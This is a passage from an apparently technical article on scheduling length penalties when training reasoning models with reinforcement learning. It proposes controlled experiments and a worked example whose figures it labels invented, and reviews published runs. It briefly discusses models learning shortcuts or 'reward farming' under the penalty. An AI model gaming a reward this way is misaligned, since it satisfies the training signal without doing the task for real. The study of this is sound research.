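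The experiment tested the strength of the penalty, not its timing, so it can't show whether a schedule would prevent these shortcuts. The model in the programming test had a rising penalty, with 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.4$ followed by 60 at 0.6, but there was no matching run at a constant 0.6. The experiment's tasks would still be useful for testing schedules, because a mathematics benchmark would have missed the change in strategy.

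### Running past the switch and removing the penalty

The four-arm comparison described earlier can test for delayed damage if the runs are long enough. Suppose the penalised arms all reach the same final weight by step 200 and stay at that weight until step 1,200. The developer then makes two copies of each model and trains both for another 500 steps, keeping the penalty in one and setting its weight to zero in the other. The response cap and training problems should stay the same.

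One reasonable rule is to end the hold once average length has changed by less than 2%, and accuracy by less than one point, over 200 steps. An early drop in length may not last, as Liu and colleagues found with DLER.

It also helps to plot each arm against the number of steps since its penalty began. If a schedule only postpones the damage by $d$ steps, its accuracy should roughly follow

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{schedule}}(t) \approx \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{constant}}(t-d).$$

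Suppose the constant arm loses 5 points after 400 steps under the penalty. If the late-constant arm starts its penalty at step 200 and loses 5 points by step 600, the delay has done little more than postpone the loss by 200 steps. The two arms will not match exactly, because the late-constant arm has already trained for 200 steps without a penalty.

Several seeds are essential because Lee and colleagues' two runs with identical settings ended so differently. Even five per arm is a small number. If three of the ten runs collapse, there is an 8% chance that all three are constant runs even when timing makes no difference.

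The compute needed depends heavily on the model. Lee and colleagues used about 48 GPU-hours to train their 1.7-billion-parameter model for 1,200 steps. At that rate, 20 runs to step 1,200 would take 960 GPU-hours. Continuing all of them for 500 more steps would add 400, and the 15 branches without the penalty would add 300. The total of 1,660 GPU-hours is about three times what Lee and colleagues used for their 11 full training runs.

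Held-out tests should include problems much harder than the training set. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a constant penalty on every reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. The tests should also cover another subject and at least one task that requires careful reading, such as finding a spelling mistake in a long text. Developers should run them with a high token limit as well as the usual one, and count reasoning and answer tokens separately.

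The arm without a penalty needs the same tests, and it may have its own problems. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a Llama model trained with a reward that depended on length had steadier accuracy than one trained with an ordinary correctness reward.

### A worked example

These results are invented. Each cell gives average accuracy and length over five seeds on held-out mathematics problems. Schedule A ramps the penalty up between steps 100 and 200, while schedule B switches it on at full strength at step 200.

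| Arm | Step 300 | Step 700 | Step 1,200 | Step 1,700, penalty kept | Step 1,700, penalty removed at 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70%, 6,000 | 73%, 6,200 | 74%, 6,300 | 74%, 6,300 | |
| Constant from the start | 64%, 2,600 | 65%, 2,100 | 65%, 2,000 | 65%, 2,000 | 68%, 5,900 |
| Schedule A | 70%, 3,900 | 71%, 2,300 | 71%, 2,000 | 71%, 2,000 | 74%, 6,200 |
| Schedule B | 70%, 4,000 | 68%, 2,400 | 65%, 2,000 | 65%, 2,000 | 68%, 5,900 |

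At step 300, both schedules are 6 points ahead of the constant penalty, so someone who stopped the comparison there would recommend either one. But the models trained with the schedules still write responses about 1,300 tokens longer than those trained with the constant penalty, which suggests that they have not finished adapting.

By step 1,200, schedule B has fallen to the same accuracy and length as the constant penalty, so it only delayed the drop in accuracy. Schedule A has reached the same length with 6 points more accuracy and keeps that lead for another 500 steps. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference between two arms is about 0.95 points. The 6-point gap is therefore much larger than seed variation would explain, but schedule B could still differ from the constant penalty by a point or two.

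The last column shows how the penalty affected the model's underlying ability. Schedule A's model returns to 74% once its responses can grow again, which matches the model that never had a penalty. Its 3-point loss came from writing shorter responses and was reversible. After 500 steps of ordinary training without the penalty, the models from schedule B and the constant arm write almost as much as the unpenalised model but still score 6 points lower, so they have lost some ability that this training did not restore.

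If accuracy returned to 74% in every arm after the penalty was removed, the penalty would have lowered it only temporarily. The best outcome would be for responses to stay near 2,000 tokens with no loss of accuracy, because a developer could then use a temporary penalty to shorten responses permanently.

Results on the held-out tasks could still change the recommendation. Suppose the model trained with schedule A scored 84% on a spelling test, while the unpenalised model scored 94%. Schedule A would have preserved mathematics accuracy but still taught the model a shortcut. If the schedule A model's score returned to 94% after the penalty was removed, the shortcut would depend on the penalty staying in place.

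### The closest published runs

No published run appears to combine a long hold at the final weight, a constant-weight control and a branch with the penalty removed. Many scheduled runs stop soon after the schedule ends. Hammoud and colleagues' shrinking-budget run spent only its last 150 steps at the final budget, and the bonus in *ARM* reached its final value as training finished. Yuan and colleagues' switch can turn off again at any time, so there is no single point from which to measure a hold.

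*SIRI* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a removal test. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for three 640-step cycles, moving the response cap smoothly between 16K and 8K. The table compares the model when the cap was at its lowest in the last cycle with the same model 320 steps later, when the cap was back at 16K. The last column shows how much of the earlier shortening had disappeared.

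| Benchmark | Before training | Cap at 8K | Cap back at 16K | Shortening reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.4%, 4,745 tokens | 87.7%, 2,881 tokens | 88.4%, 4,633 tokens | 94% |
| AMC | 61.8%, 8,449 | 74.6%, 4,700 | 75.9%, 7,396 | 72% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.2%, 12,333 | 40.4%, 7,093 | 43.6%, 10,049 | 56% |

Response length largely followed the current cap, even after three rounds of compression, as the final-weight hypothesis predicts. The frequency of the word "wait" also fell and rose with the cap. Compression did no lasting damage to accuracy, which rose slightly when the cap was relaxed and ended close to that of a comparison run with a single 8K stage followed by 16K (42.8% on AIME 2024, with 10,453 tokens).

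Response lengths may still be changing when a removal branch ends. Wen and colleagues found that response length reached its highest and lowest points 100–200 steps after the cap did, so a 100-step removal branch could be very misleading. They also tried cycles of 320 and 480 steps, which caused sharper drops in accuracy during compression. But their experiment changed a cap instead of a penalty, and it had no arm that kept the cap at 8K for the same number of steps.

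Longer runs exist, but they don't test whether a schedule has only delayed reward farming. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes more than 3,000 steps of training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a scheduled length penalty. Performance kept improving, so a scheduled penalty is compatible with long training. However, the recipe also changed prompt selection and periodically reset the reference model, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the schedule.

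*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that using a length penalty instead of interrupting overlong responses, its usual method, did not improve performance in a comparison at 16,000 GPU-hours. The penalty applied only to correct answers longer than 12,000 tokens and had no schedule.

Researchers who have already compared a schedule with a constant weight could fill much of the gap with little extra compute. They could train the final checkpoint from each arm for another 500 steps with only the correctness reward, and report accuracy and length every 100 steps.
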